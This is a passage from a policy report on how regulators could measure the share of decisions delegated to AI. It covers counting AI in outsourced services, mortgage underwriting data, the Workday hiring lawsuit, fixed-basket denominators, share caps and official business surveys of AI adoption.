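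A high approval weight doesn't mean that a firm's decisions are bad, since its AI may give good advice. In the agent trial, three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, although those 11 were less experienced on average. The weight measures who settles the outcome, so a firm should report the quality of its decisions separately.

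Influence that comes before the final approval is the hardest to detect. In the trial, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the farm programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. A test of that last step alone would give a weight of about 0.18, and the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold after adjusting for the analysts' characteristics. But the analysts based their recommendations partly on numbers produced by the agent's preferred methods. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

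The insurer could have the same problem if its software chooses which photographs a reviewer sees. The reviewer might judge every draft carefully and still reach the software's answer, because the photograph that contradicts it isn't in the file. Some of the planted errors should therefore pair incomplete or misleading evidence with a draft that follows correctly from it. A reviewer would catch those only by going back to what the claimant sent.

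## Counting AI inside purchased software and outsourced services

The software that chooses which photographs a reviewer sees may come from another company, and the reviewer may work for a different company again. In 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of the AI use cases that UK financial firms reported. A regulator therefore has to decide whether an organisation's delegation share includes AI that belongs to other companies.

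### Three boundaries

The narrowest boundary includes only decisions made by the organisation's own AI. A wider one adds decisions made or shaped by AI embedded in software the organisation buys. The widest also includes decisions that suppliers make with AI on the organisation's behalf.

The insurer's fully automated share depends on where this boundary lies and on who runs stream A, even if the software treats every claim the same way.

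| Who handles stream A | Own AI only | Adding AI in bought software | Adding suppliers' AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer, with software it wrote | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The insurer, with software it bought | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| An outside claims handler, with the handler's software | 0% | 0% | 70% |

After sending stream A to the handler, the insurer has 30,000 decisions of its own, none fully automated. If AI-drafted approvals are counted in full, its reported share of decisions delegated to AI falls from 95% to 83%, although claimants see no change. The insurer may have outsourced the work for ordinary business reasons or to lower the figure.

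Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions face a similar problem. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard, divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as from its own boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain. The three scopes correspond roughly to an organisation's own AI, the AI in the software it buys and the AI its suppliers use.

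Double counting is also a known problem in carbon accounting. When a haulier delivers a shop's stock, the emissions from its diesel count as scope 1 for the haulier and scope 3 for the shop. This does little harm if the shop only wants to find the part of its supply chain that emits the most, but adding up every company's three scopes would greatly overstate a country's emissions.

Double counting would also distort delegation shares. If the insurer and the handler both report the 70,000 phone claims, adding their figures gives 140,000 automated decisions out of 170,000, or 82%. If each reports only the decisions it makes itself, the total is 70,000 out of 100,000, or the correct 70%. A regulator could use these narrower figures for national totals, and use figures that include suppliers' decisions to compare companies or set limits on them.

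A delegation share should probably include only decisions that the organisation would otherwise have to make itself, whereas Scope 3 carbon accounting includes nearly everything a company buys. A refusal that the handler sends to one of the insurer's customers is the insurer's decision, but the price a stationery supplier sets for its paper using AI is not.

### Adding suppliers' shares

An organisation's total share is an average of its own share and its suppliers' shares, weighted by how much of the work each does:

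total share = *kd* + *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *k* is the fraction of decisions the organisation keeps, and *d* is the share of those that AI makes, including AI in bought software. Each *f* is the fraction of decisions that goes to one supplier, and *s* is AI's share of that supplier's decisions. *k* and all the *f* values add up to 1. The insurer keeps 30% of its claims, with none fully automated, and sends 70% to a handler that automates all of them. AI's total share is therefore 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1, or 70%.

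The formula is recursive because suppliers have suppliers too. Finding the handler's share means applying the formula to the handler, then to any firm the handler uses, and so on down to firms that pass no work on. If the handler sends 10,000 of the phone claims to a subcontractor whose staff decide them by hand, the handler's share falls to 86% and the insurer's to 60%. If the subcontractor won't disclose how it decides those claims, the insurer can only report a range of 60% to 70%.

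A supplier's company-wide share is the wrong number to use for *s*. If the handler also settles 130,000 claims by hand for other insurers, AI decides 70,000 of the handler's 200,000 claims, or 35%. Using 35% for *s* would give the insurer a total of 24.5%, even though AI decides 70% of the insurer's claims. The insurer therefore needs figures from the handler that cover only the insurer's own claims, and a supplier with hundreds of clients may not keep separate figures for each.

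### Underwriting software in US mortgages

Mortgage lending in the United States is a good test of whether organisations can report their use of other companies' software. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires many lenders to report on each application they receive, including the name of any automated underwriting system they used. These systems assess the credit risk of an application and whether the loan qualifies for purchase, insurance or a guarantee.

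The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out the relevant fields.

| Field | What the lender enters |
|---|---|
| 11 | What happened to the application, such as a loan, a denial or a withdrawal |
| 96–100 | Codes for up to five underwriting systems: four named systems, "other" or "internal proprietary system" |
| 101 | The name of any "other" system |
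| 102–106 | Codes for up to five results, such as "approve/eligible", "accept" or "refer with caution" |
| 107 | Any result that has no code |

Of the four named systems, Desktop Underwriter belongs to Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor belongs to Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. TOTAL Scorecard and the Guaranteed Underwriting System serve federal loan insurance and guarantee programmes.

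These systems can take over work that people used to do. The Federal Housing Administration once required an underwriter to review each credit application personally. Since 1998 it has let lenders use an acceptable risk classification from an approved system instead. HUD's *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000) made this change final.

Comparing a system's result with the lender's action gives a rough delegation share. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications through one system, which approves 800 and refers 200 with caution. The lender then approves 780 of the 800 and denies 150 of the 200. The system's share is 78% if only the matching approvals count as its decisions, and 93% if denials after a referral count too. The lower figure is easier to defend because a person can still underwrite a referred loan by hand, but even that figure measures only how often the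 lender's action agreed with the system's result.

Adding up the uses of each system would double count some applications, because lenders can report up to five systems for one application. If a lender ran all 1,000 of its applications through one system and 600 of them through a second, the two systems' shares would add up to 160%. A regulator should count each application once and then note which systems handled it.

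The data can also reveal when many loans depend on the same underwriting system, which individual lenders' shares would hide. Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026) gives the number of filers for 2025 as about 4,768. Rocket Mortgage made the most loans, 429,332, and had a 6.33% market share, according to American Banker's *Rocket leads UWM in 2025 HMDA loan count, trails in volume*. That implies about 6.8 million loans in all. If half of them went through one underwriting system, a change to its criteria could affect nearly eight times as many loans as a policy change at Rocket.

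The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* explains that anyone can download the loan records for all lenders in one file. Outsiders can use this file to count how often lenders use each system. But under a privacy policy the CFPB adopted in 2018, the public version omits the system's result, so only regulators can check how often lenders follow it.

A larger gap comes from the definition of an underwriting system. The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* limits the term to tools from a securitizer (a company that bundles loans into investments) or a federal insurer or guarantor. A lender that buys an AI credit model from an ordinary software company doesn't have to name the model in these fields. The fields also don't distinguish AI from simpler software.

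Some smaller banks and credit unions are exempt from these fields. If 15% of applications came from exempt lenders, and the other lenders used a listed system for 90% of theirs, the overall share could be from 76.5% to 91.5%. The exemption exists because reporting costs small lenders far more per application. A comment letter from the NCRC (2026), a coalition that supports the data collection, cites CFPB estimates of $0.47 per application for large lenders and $42 for small ones, in 2018 dollars.

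The fields that lenders must report did not change for 2026, but fewer lenders may have to report them. A March 2026 executive order directed the CFPB to consider a higher asset threshold for exemptions, according to Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026) reported that in June the agency was working on the order, but Financial Services Perspectives' (2026) summary of the agency's July rulemaking agenda mentions no change to the mortgage data rule. A higher threshold could change the measured share even if every lender kept using the same software.

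### Vendors in federal AI inventories

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. For the 2024 inventories, the Office of Management and Budget asked whether an agency had developed each system in-house, under contract or both. It also asked for the contract's identification number and whether the agency had access to the code. The contract numbers can help show which companies' systems an agency relies on.

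Like Australia's privacy policies, these inventories list uses of software but don't count decisions, so they can't be used to calculate the share delegated to AI. They may also omit many purchased tools, because the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. The exclusion is reasonable for a tool that only corrects punctuation, but the same word processor might also summarise a disability claim for the official who decides it.

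### Whose decision is a vendor's screening?

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, depends partly on who makes the decision when an employer uses a vendor's tool. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). He alleges that Workday's AI tools unfairly penalise older candidates.

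Workday argued that it wasn't liable under the employment laws because it wasn't the applicants' employer (Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). The court rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers. It was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

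In May 2025 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* let the age claims proceed provisionally as a collective action that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). A June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss wasn't a final ruling on the merits either, according to the law firm Duane Morris. So the court has accepted that delegation is plausible but has not found that software rejected Mobley or anyone else.

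A court can hold an employer and its vendor liable for the same rejection, but a national count should include that rejection only once. Under the agent theory, the vendor acts on the employer's behalf, which suggests counting the rejection in the employer's total and recording the vendor's name beside it. If the vendor counted it instead, an employer could buy screening software and report that AI rejected none of its applicants.

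The vendor's name matters because many employers may use the same vendor's software, a concentration that also appears in mortgages. If Mobley's allegations are right, Workday's software influenced more than 100 rejections, each of which would barely change the share of decisions that the employer concerned delegates to AI. The court accepted that his allegations described a "unified policy", because the same Workday AI recommendation tool rated or filtered the people who applied (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). A regulator who looked only at each employer's figures would miss such a policy.

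### When an update adds AI

An organisation can't report AI that it doesn't know it has. Vendors update much business software remotely, often several times a year, but a buyer may have checked it for AI only once, before signing the contract. For example, the fraud score that the insurer's adjusters see in stream C might come from a dozen fixed rules until March and from a neural network after that, with the screen still showing a number from 0 to 100. The vendor may not know either, if the change came from one of its own suppliers.

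One remedy is to make vendors declare which functions use AI and when that changes. This takes little work, because one declaration can serve thousands of customers, and the vendor is usually best placed to know. But vendors have commercial reasons to slant their answers. A company that advertises its software as intelligent may call simple rules AI, while one that sells to cautious insurers may describe its AI as "advanced analytics". Vendors also cannot declare how much their customers rely on the software. A vendor may know that a fraud score comes from a neural network but not whether adjusters weigh the score against other evidence or simply accept it.

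The insurer's contract could go further and require 30 days' notice before an update adds AI, the right to switch the new feature off, and a monthly count of the decisions it affects. It could also require suppliers to get the same information from their own suppliers, which the recursive formula depends on. A large insurer might get these terms, but a small one that buys a standard subscription probably has to accept whatever the vendor offers. Regulators can strengthen the buyer's position by expecting such terms. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that US banking agencies have proposed revised guidance on managing third-party risk, and a notice requirement would fit in such guidance.

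Testing doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty. The insurer could run a fixed set of old claims through the software every month and look for changes in the scores. If an update changes the score on 1% of claims, a random set of 100 would miss the change 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a set of 500 would miss it less than 1% of the time. A changed score doesn't prove that the vendor added AI, since the vendor may only have edited a rule. A neural network that closely copies the old rules could also go undetected.

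For most buyers, the best arrangement is probably a declaration backed by a notice clause, with monthly tests so that the buyer can ask about any change the vendor didn't announce. Testing is harder when a supplier does the whole job. The insurer can send the handler invented phone claims and time the replies. An answer within two seconds at three in the morning would strongly suggest software, but a reply the next afternoon would prove very little, because the handler's software could have decided the claim at once and delayed the letter.

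## Fixing the denominator when AI makes new decisions cheap

Suppose the insurer handles claims as before but buys AI that decides when and how to remind each customer about renewals and missing documents. The AI makes 900,000 of these decisions a year. Nobody made them before, because every customer got the same letter on the same day. The fully automated share rises from 70% (70,000 of 100,000 decisions) to 97% (970,000 of 1,000,000), although people still decide everything they decided last year.

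The larger denominator also hides real handovers. If the insurer dismissed every reviewer in stream B and let the drafts take effect, the share would rise from 97% to 99.5%. If the reminders were not counted, it would rise from 70% to 95%, which a regulator would be much more likely to notice.

Weighting decisions by hours doesn't solve the problem. If a person would need a minute to choose each reminder, the AI has replaced 15,000 hours of work that nobody would have paid for, and the share of hours replaced rises from 47.3% to 61.8%. Weighting by money leaves the share unchanged, but only because no claim depends on a reminder.

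### Decisions nobody made before

Online advertising has already multiplied decisions in this way. A furniture shop might once have chosen two magazines a year to advertise in. Now its AI can bid for ad space on each web page a likely customer opens, in auctions that finish before the page loads. If the AI makes two million bids a year and the staff make 5,000 other decisions, AI's share of decisions is 99.8%, yet the staff have given up only the choice of magazines. Most bids may also lose, much as most orders in securities markets never lead to a trade.

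Individual pricing is a harder case. A supermarket manager who sets one price for coffee makes one decision, while AI that offers each of 300,000 loyalty card holders a personal discount makes 300,000. Nearly all of these decisions are new, but together they also replace the manager's decision, because few customers now pay the shelf price.

AI agents can take thousands of steps on a single job. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read them all. Mathematicians had never made most of the agents' small choices themselves, so they had not delegated them. Pistillo and colleagues warned that this volume inflates ratios like agent workdays.

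A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected more generally that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. The commenter argued that even if engineers worked much faster, they wouldn't write as much code by hand as engineers with AI produce. Writing code by hand would still take a lot of time, so they would spend more of their time on other things.

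In an August 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported using Claude in 59% of their work, and estimated that nobody would have done 27% of that work without it (Anthropic (2025)). The new work included data dashboards and small repairs that people had been putting off. If the 27% applies evenly, about 16% of all their work was new, and leaving it out lowers the share involving Claude from 59% to about 51%. These figures are employees' guesses, and using Claude isn't the same as delegating to it. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

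People also seem to choose different work when they have AI. In a study of AI's effect on developer productivity (METR, 2026), some developers said they attempted different types of tasks with AI agents, choosing ones that suited AI's strengths. In a separate survey (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. A count of tasks or decisions could therefore grow much faster than the value of the work.

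### A fixed basket

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. If beef becomes expensive and shoppers switch to chicken, their spending reflects both the change in prices and the change in diet. A price index isolates the change in prices by using a fixed basket of goods. The basket can contain the quantities people bought in a base year (a Laspeyres index) or the quantities they buy now (a Paasche index). Cunningham (2026) points out in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that the same choice arises with AI-assisted tasks, because the time people spend on them can be measured before or after they adopt AI.

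A regulator could fix a basket of decision types in the same way:

base-year share = (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Each numbered item is a type of decision, *b* is how many the organisation made in the base year, and *a* is the fraction that AI makes now. The current-year share uses this year's counts instead of *b*. The reminders have a *b* of zero, so they don't affect the insurer's fully automated share, which stays at 70%.

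Suppose the insurer also starts covering headphones, which adds 100,000 claims to stream A, and lets software settle a fifth of stream B on its own. Leaving out the reminders, software decides 175,000 of 200,000 claims this year, or 87.5%. With base-year weights, the share is 70% plus a fifth of 25%, or 75%. Of the 17.5-point rise, 5 points come from handing over decisions that people used to make and 12.5 from the growth in small claims.

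METR (2026) makes a similar comparison to measure how much AI raises productivity. In its example, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour, until AI halves the time for code. The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a productivity gain of 33%. But the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more code changes, and the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, if people divide their time to get the most value from it, the gain in value lies between these two figures. The range is wider when AI speeds up tasks more unevenly. If a code change once took five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new mix.

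Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the new mix can exaggerate the gain without limit. They use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that are worth doing only when they take almost no time or money. For example, one of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Writing such software by hand could have taken him months, but he had done almost none of it before, which suggests that it wasn't worth much to him. The insurer's reminders are probably similar, since the company never thought it worth paying anyone to choose them.

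There is no agreed true share of decisions delegated to AI, so the base-year and current-year figures can't be shown to lie on either side of it. A regulator should therefore publish both. If only the current-year share rises, the mix of decisions has changed, but people haven't delegated more of the old ones to AI.

The types in the basket also need to be narrow. If the insurer's basket had a single type, "claims", the base-year share in the headphones example would be 87.5% instead of 75%. METR makes a similar criticism of an Anthropic estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. The estimate uses a fixed list of occupational tasks but assumes that the 80% time saving found in Claude conversations applies to the whole of each task. A translator may save that much time on the paragraphs she gives Claude and much less on the rest.

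### New decisions that matter

The main argument against a fixed basket is that some new decisions matter more than the old ones. Suppose a manager at the insurer approved a single price list for renewals in the base year, and three years later AI sets a separate price for each of 200,000 customers. AI now decides what every customer pays, but the share barely changes, because the basket excludes individual prices and includes the old price list as only one decision among 100,000.

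These decisions shouldn't be dismissed as Cadillac tasks, because some customers now pay more as a result. If the insurer could have priced each customer by hand but chose not to, the extra profit presumably wasn't worth the cost of the staff. But that choice reflects only the value to the insurer, which had no reason to count customers' losses.

A fixed basket is also a poor measure of the loss of human influence over the economy that worries Kulveit and colleagues. People could keep making every decision they make now and still lose influence if AI makes most of the important new ones.

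Updating the basket helps, but not if the new weights are just counts of decisions. If each type's weight were its average number of decisions over the previous five years, one year of reminders would raise the insurer's share from 70% to 89%, and a second year would raise it to 93%. The regulator would need to review each new type of decision individually and give it a weight that reflects its consequences.

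The regulator would also have to connect the old basket to the new one. Statisticians often do this for prices by multiplying the changes together, which works because a price index has no upper limit, but a share can't exceed 100%. If AI's share rose from 60% to 80% in the old basket and then from 40% to 60% in the new one, the chained figure would be 80% × 1.5, or 120%. It would be better to calculate the share with both baskets for one overlapping year and show the break in the series.

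### Other ways to deal with the volume

A materiality floor leaves out decisions too small to matter. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten code changes in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. If AI made the nine minor changes and the developer made the critical one, AI's share would be 90% by simple count but zero with a floor that excluded minor changes.

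Small decisions can add up to a lot of harm. If AI charges each of 300,000 supermarket customers 20 cents more for coffee every week, customers pay about $3.1 million more a year, but a $1 floor on single decisions would exclude every one of those increases. The regulator could avoid this by applying the floor to the yearly total for each type of decision. A floor on single decisions could also exclude too much of the insurer's work. At $500, it would remove every claim in stream A and cut the fully automated share to zero.

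A separate count lists new types of decision beside the main share. A regulator could adapt a question from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* about how much of the work people did with Claude no one would have done otherwise. But after a few years, people will struggle to say what they would have done without AI. An easier rule would be to call a type new if nobody at the organisation made such decisions in the base year. The insurer would then report that software alone made 70% of its 100,000 established decisions and all of its 900,000 new ones. Reporting both figures would suit a disclosure duty, but a cap would still need a rule for combining them.

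A regulator could avoid using a denominator by setting a minimum number of human decisions. It might require people at the insurer to decide at least 25,000 claims a year, however many decisions AI makes. In the closest existing proposal, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies list the decisions they reserve for people, but the list would not set how many decisions people must make. A minimum would be hard to meet in a year with few claims, and people could meet it with trivial decisions. Whether the insurer meets the minimum also depends on the approval weight. If each approval in stream B counts as 80% delegated, the 25,000 approvals count as only 5,000 human decisions, and the insurer's total is 10,000 instead of 30,000.

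The table shows how each measure changes with the reminders, and then with the loss of the stream B reviewers. Each share is the proportion of decisions that are fully automated, and the last row counts each approval as a human decision.

| Measure | Before the reminders | With reminders | With reminders but no stream B reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 70% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Fixed basket | 70% | 70% | 95% |
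| Floor of $100 a decision | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Separate count | 70% | 70%, plus 900,000 new decisions | 95%, plus 900,000 new decisions |
| Number of human decisions | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

All four remedies would show the loss of the reviewers, but they differ in how they count individual renewal prices. The fixed basket and the human minimum would leave them out, a floor on yearly totals would include them, and a separate count would list them as new. The best choice for reporting is probably a fixed basket with a separate count of any new type of decision whose yearly total exceeds a floor.

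### What a share cap rewards

A cap on the simple count has another problem, which follows from the arithmetic. Let *A* be the number of decisions AI makes, *H* the number people make and *s* the cap. The rule is

*A* ≤ *s*(*A* + *H*)

Moving the AI decisions to one side gives *A*(1 − *s*) ≤ *sH*, and so

*A* ≤ *H* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

Under a cap of *s* on the AI share, each added human decision permits *s*/(1 − *s*) more AI decisions. This is 1 at a 50% cap, about 2.33 (0.7/0.3) at 70%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The cap therefore limits AI decisions only in proportion to human ones, so a company can comply either by delegating fewer decisions or by having humans make more.

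If the reminders are excluded and approvals count as human decisions, the insurer is exactly at a 70% cap. If it buys a rival that handles only house fires, and people decide the rival's 5,000 claims, it may let AI make another 11,667 decisions. If a mild winter reduces house fires by 1,000, the cap allows AI to decide only 69,300 of the remaining 99,000 claims, so people must decide 700 phone claims that the software would have decided, even though nothing about those claims has changed. To introduce the reminders lawfully, the insurer would need people to make another 385,714 decisions, which would strongly tempt it to pad the total deliberately.

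### The parallel with fuel standards

Economists have studied a similar rule for fuel. In 2007 California's governor ordered a low carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy that fuel producers supply. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that such a standard can raise total emissions. Producers can meet it by selling less high-carbon fuel or more low-carbon fuel, and they generally have reason to do both, because the standard works like a tax on fuels above the limit and a subsidy for fuels below it.

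Suppose petrol emits 10 tonnes of carbon per unit of energy and ethanol emits 6. A producer that sells 60 units of petrol and 40 of ethanol emits 840 tonnes, or 8.4 per unit. If it switches to 55 units of each, it meets a standard of 8 per unit but emits 880 tonnes.

Holland and colleagues say their analysis applies to any policy that limits a rate when its real target is an amount. They cite South African school exams, where the pass rate rose after 1997 while the number of passes fell slightly. Other researchers attributed this partly to political pressure on schools to raise pass rates. A share cap has the same structure as the fuel standard, with AI decisions as the high-carbon fuel and human decisions as the low-carbon one.

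The parallel fails because ethanol contains carbon, so extra ethanol adds to emissions directly, while extra human decisions only allow the company to make more AI decisions, which it may not want. A cap could still increase AI decisions if adding human decisions also means adding AI ones. Suppose a company with 80,000 AI decisions and 20,000 human ones faces a 70% cap, and each new case needs one of each. By taking on 25,000 new cases, it would reach exactly 70%, with 105,000 AI decisions instead of 80,000.

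A fuel standard could increase emissions, but in simulations of US petrol and ethanol, Holland and colleagues found that it would probably reduce them, by as much as 45% in one case where it cut carbon per unit of energy by 10%. Their stronger objection was the high cost of the reductions. Nobody has run comparable simulations for a delegation cap, so the fuel result points to a possible problem with incentives but doesn't predict what a cap would do.

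Holland and colleagues also analysed a standard that divides this year's emissions by a past year's energy production. A producer can't change past production, so selling more ethanol no longer lets it sell more petrol, and any binding limit reduces emissions. The equivalent for the insurer would be to limit this year's AI decisions to 70% of its 100,000 base-year decisions, or 70,000, however many decisions people make. Unlike a fixed basket, this rule would count the reminders, which would bring the insurer's AI decisions to 970% of its base-year total. The base year would set the company's allowance for as long as the rule lasted, and a company that knew the year in advance could inflate the number of decisions it made that year.

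A regulator also has to decide whether it wants to limit the number of decisions AI makes or preserve a certain proportion of human influence. A cap on AI's share of decisions is a poor substitute for a limit on the number, but it comes closer to preserving human influence, provided decisions are weighted by importance.

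## What official business surveys can and cannot supply

A regulator needs figures from thousands of firms, whichever denominator it chooses. National statistics offices already ask firms about AI in large, regular and mostly public surveys, but nearly all of these surveys measure only adoption rates.

### How the surveys ask

The US Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. The sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The survey covers nonfarm employers of every size.

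Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" Since November 2025, the question has ended "in any of its business functions?" Firms can answer yes, no or "do not know". Answering is voluntary, and the questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) encourages estimates.

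Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms with ten or more employees across 32 countries. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any business purpose (St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026)). The EU adoption rate rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

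Ireland's national figures include a category for AI that automates workflows or assists in decisions (CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*). A firm belongs in it whether its software approves invoices on its own or only suggests which ones to query, so the category does not distinguish delegating decisions to AI from using AI to assist with them.

Britain's Office for National Statistics has also asked about AI in its fortnightly survey of business conditions, and Statistics Canada has done so in its quarterly one. The Canadian question has covered the previous 12 months, so a firm that tried AI once, several months earlier, could count as a user there but not in the US survey.

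### Two changes of wording

The US series has changed its wording twice, which splits it into three parts.

| What the firm used, and where | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|
| AI, in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) |
| AI, in any business function | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", in any business function | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

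The figures from November 2025 onwards come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Census Bureau's results. Under the second wording, adoption rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026.

Firms' reported use of AI nearly doubled in a few weeks of autumn 2025 because a new survey question covered uses that the old one missed, such as marketing and accounting. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales.

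The change also affected comparisons between industries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the jump was 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those figures imply that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI on the old question, but less than three times as likely on the new one. A regulator who used the old series to decide which industries to inspect would have paid too little attention to manufacturers.

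Even the broader question may miss a lot of AI use. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the 7% of US firms that reported production use in early 2025, and got 34% for any purpose. Only half that share reported any use in response to the new US question. The economists suspect that Eurostat's list of technologies accounts for some of the difference, presumably because it reminds people of software they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI.

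The second change began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). The survey adopted it from 19 October, with a note that SI was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

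In the first results after the change, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2% (IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The new name seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has established that it caused the shift. Whether adoption rose or fell now depends on how firms that answered "do not know" are treated. Adoption fell slightly as a share of all firms but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among those that answered yes or no.

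### Counting firms or counting their workers

A firm-weighted rate counts a corner shop and a national bank equally, while an employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers. This table combines Allen's figures on US firms with Willison's averages for the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
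| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by number of firms gives an adoption rate of about 23%, and weighting it by employment gives about 34%. The largest firms barely affect the firm-weighted rate but account for more than half of the employment-weighted rate.

The Census Bureau's own researchers found a similar gap in the winter of 2025–26, when they estimated adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). A 2018 survey had already found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI-related technologies, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18% (McElheran (2024), in *A.I. Adoption in America*).

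A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives gave an employment-weighted rate of 78% in November 2025, compared with 18% in the Census survey. Weighting the Census survey by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between them, although Allen thinks that firm size and the make-up of the samples probably explain a considerable part of the gap. The remaining 46 points must come from other differences, such as who answers and how they understand the question. Executives may know more about their firms' AI than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to report that they use it.

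An employment-weighted rate of 32% means that firms using AI employ 32% of workers, not that 32% of workers use AI. If one team in a company of 10,000 uses it, all 10,000 count. For a delegation share, the right weight would be the number or importance of each firm's decisions, which neither the employment-weighted rate nor the simple share of firms provides.

### Why adoption is not delegation

A firm that drafts emails with AI and one that lets AI set every price both answer yes when a survey asks whether they use AI. The insurer has presumably answered yes since its software first paid a phone claim, and it would still answer yes if it dismissed every reviewer in stream B.

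Suppose an economy has 100 firms that each make the same number of decisions, and 25 of them use AI. If AI makes 1% of the decisions at each of those 25 firms, its share of all decisions is 0.25%. If it makes 90%, its share is 22.5%. The adoption rate is 25% in both cases. AI's share can also exceed the adoption rate if the firms that use it make more decisions than the others. If those 25 firms make 80% of the economy's decisions and AI makes 90% of theirs, its share is 72%.

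Executives' accounts suggest that much AI adoption is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

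Adoption figures help a regulator see where delegation is unlikely, because a firm that doesn't use AI has a delegation share of zero. In spring 2026, about 14% of US retailers used AI, compared with 33.9% of finance and insurance firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But a firm can wrongly report no use because it doesn't know that its accounting software contains AI.

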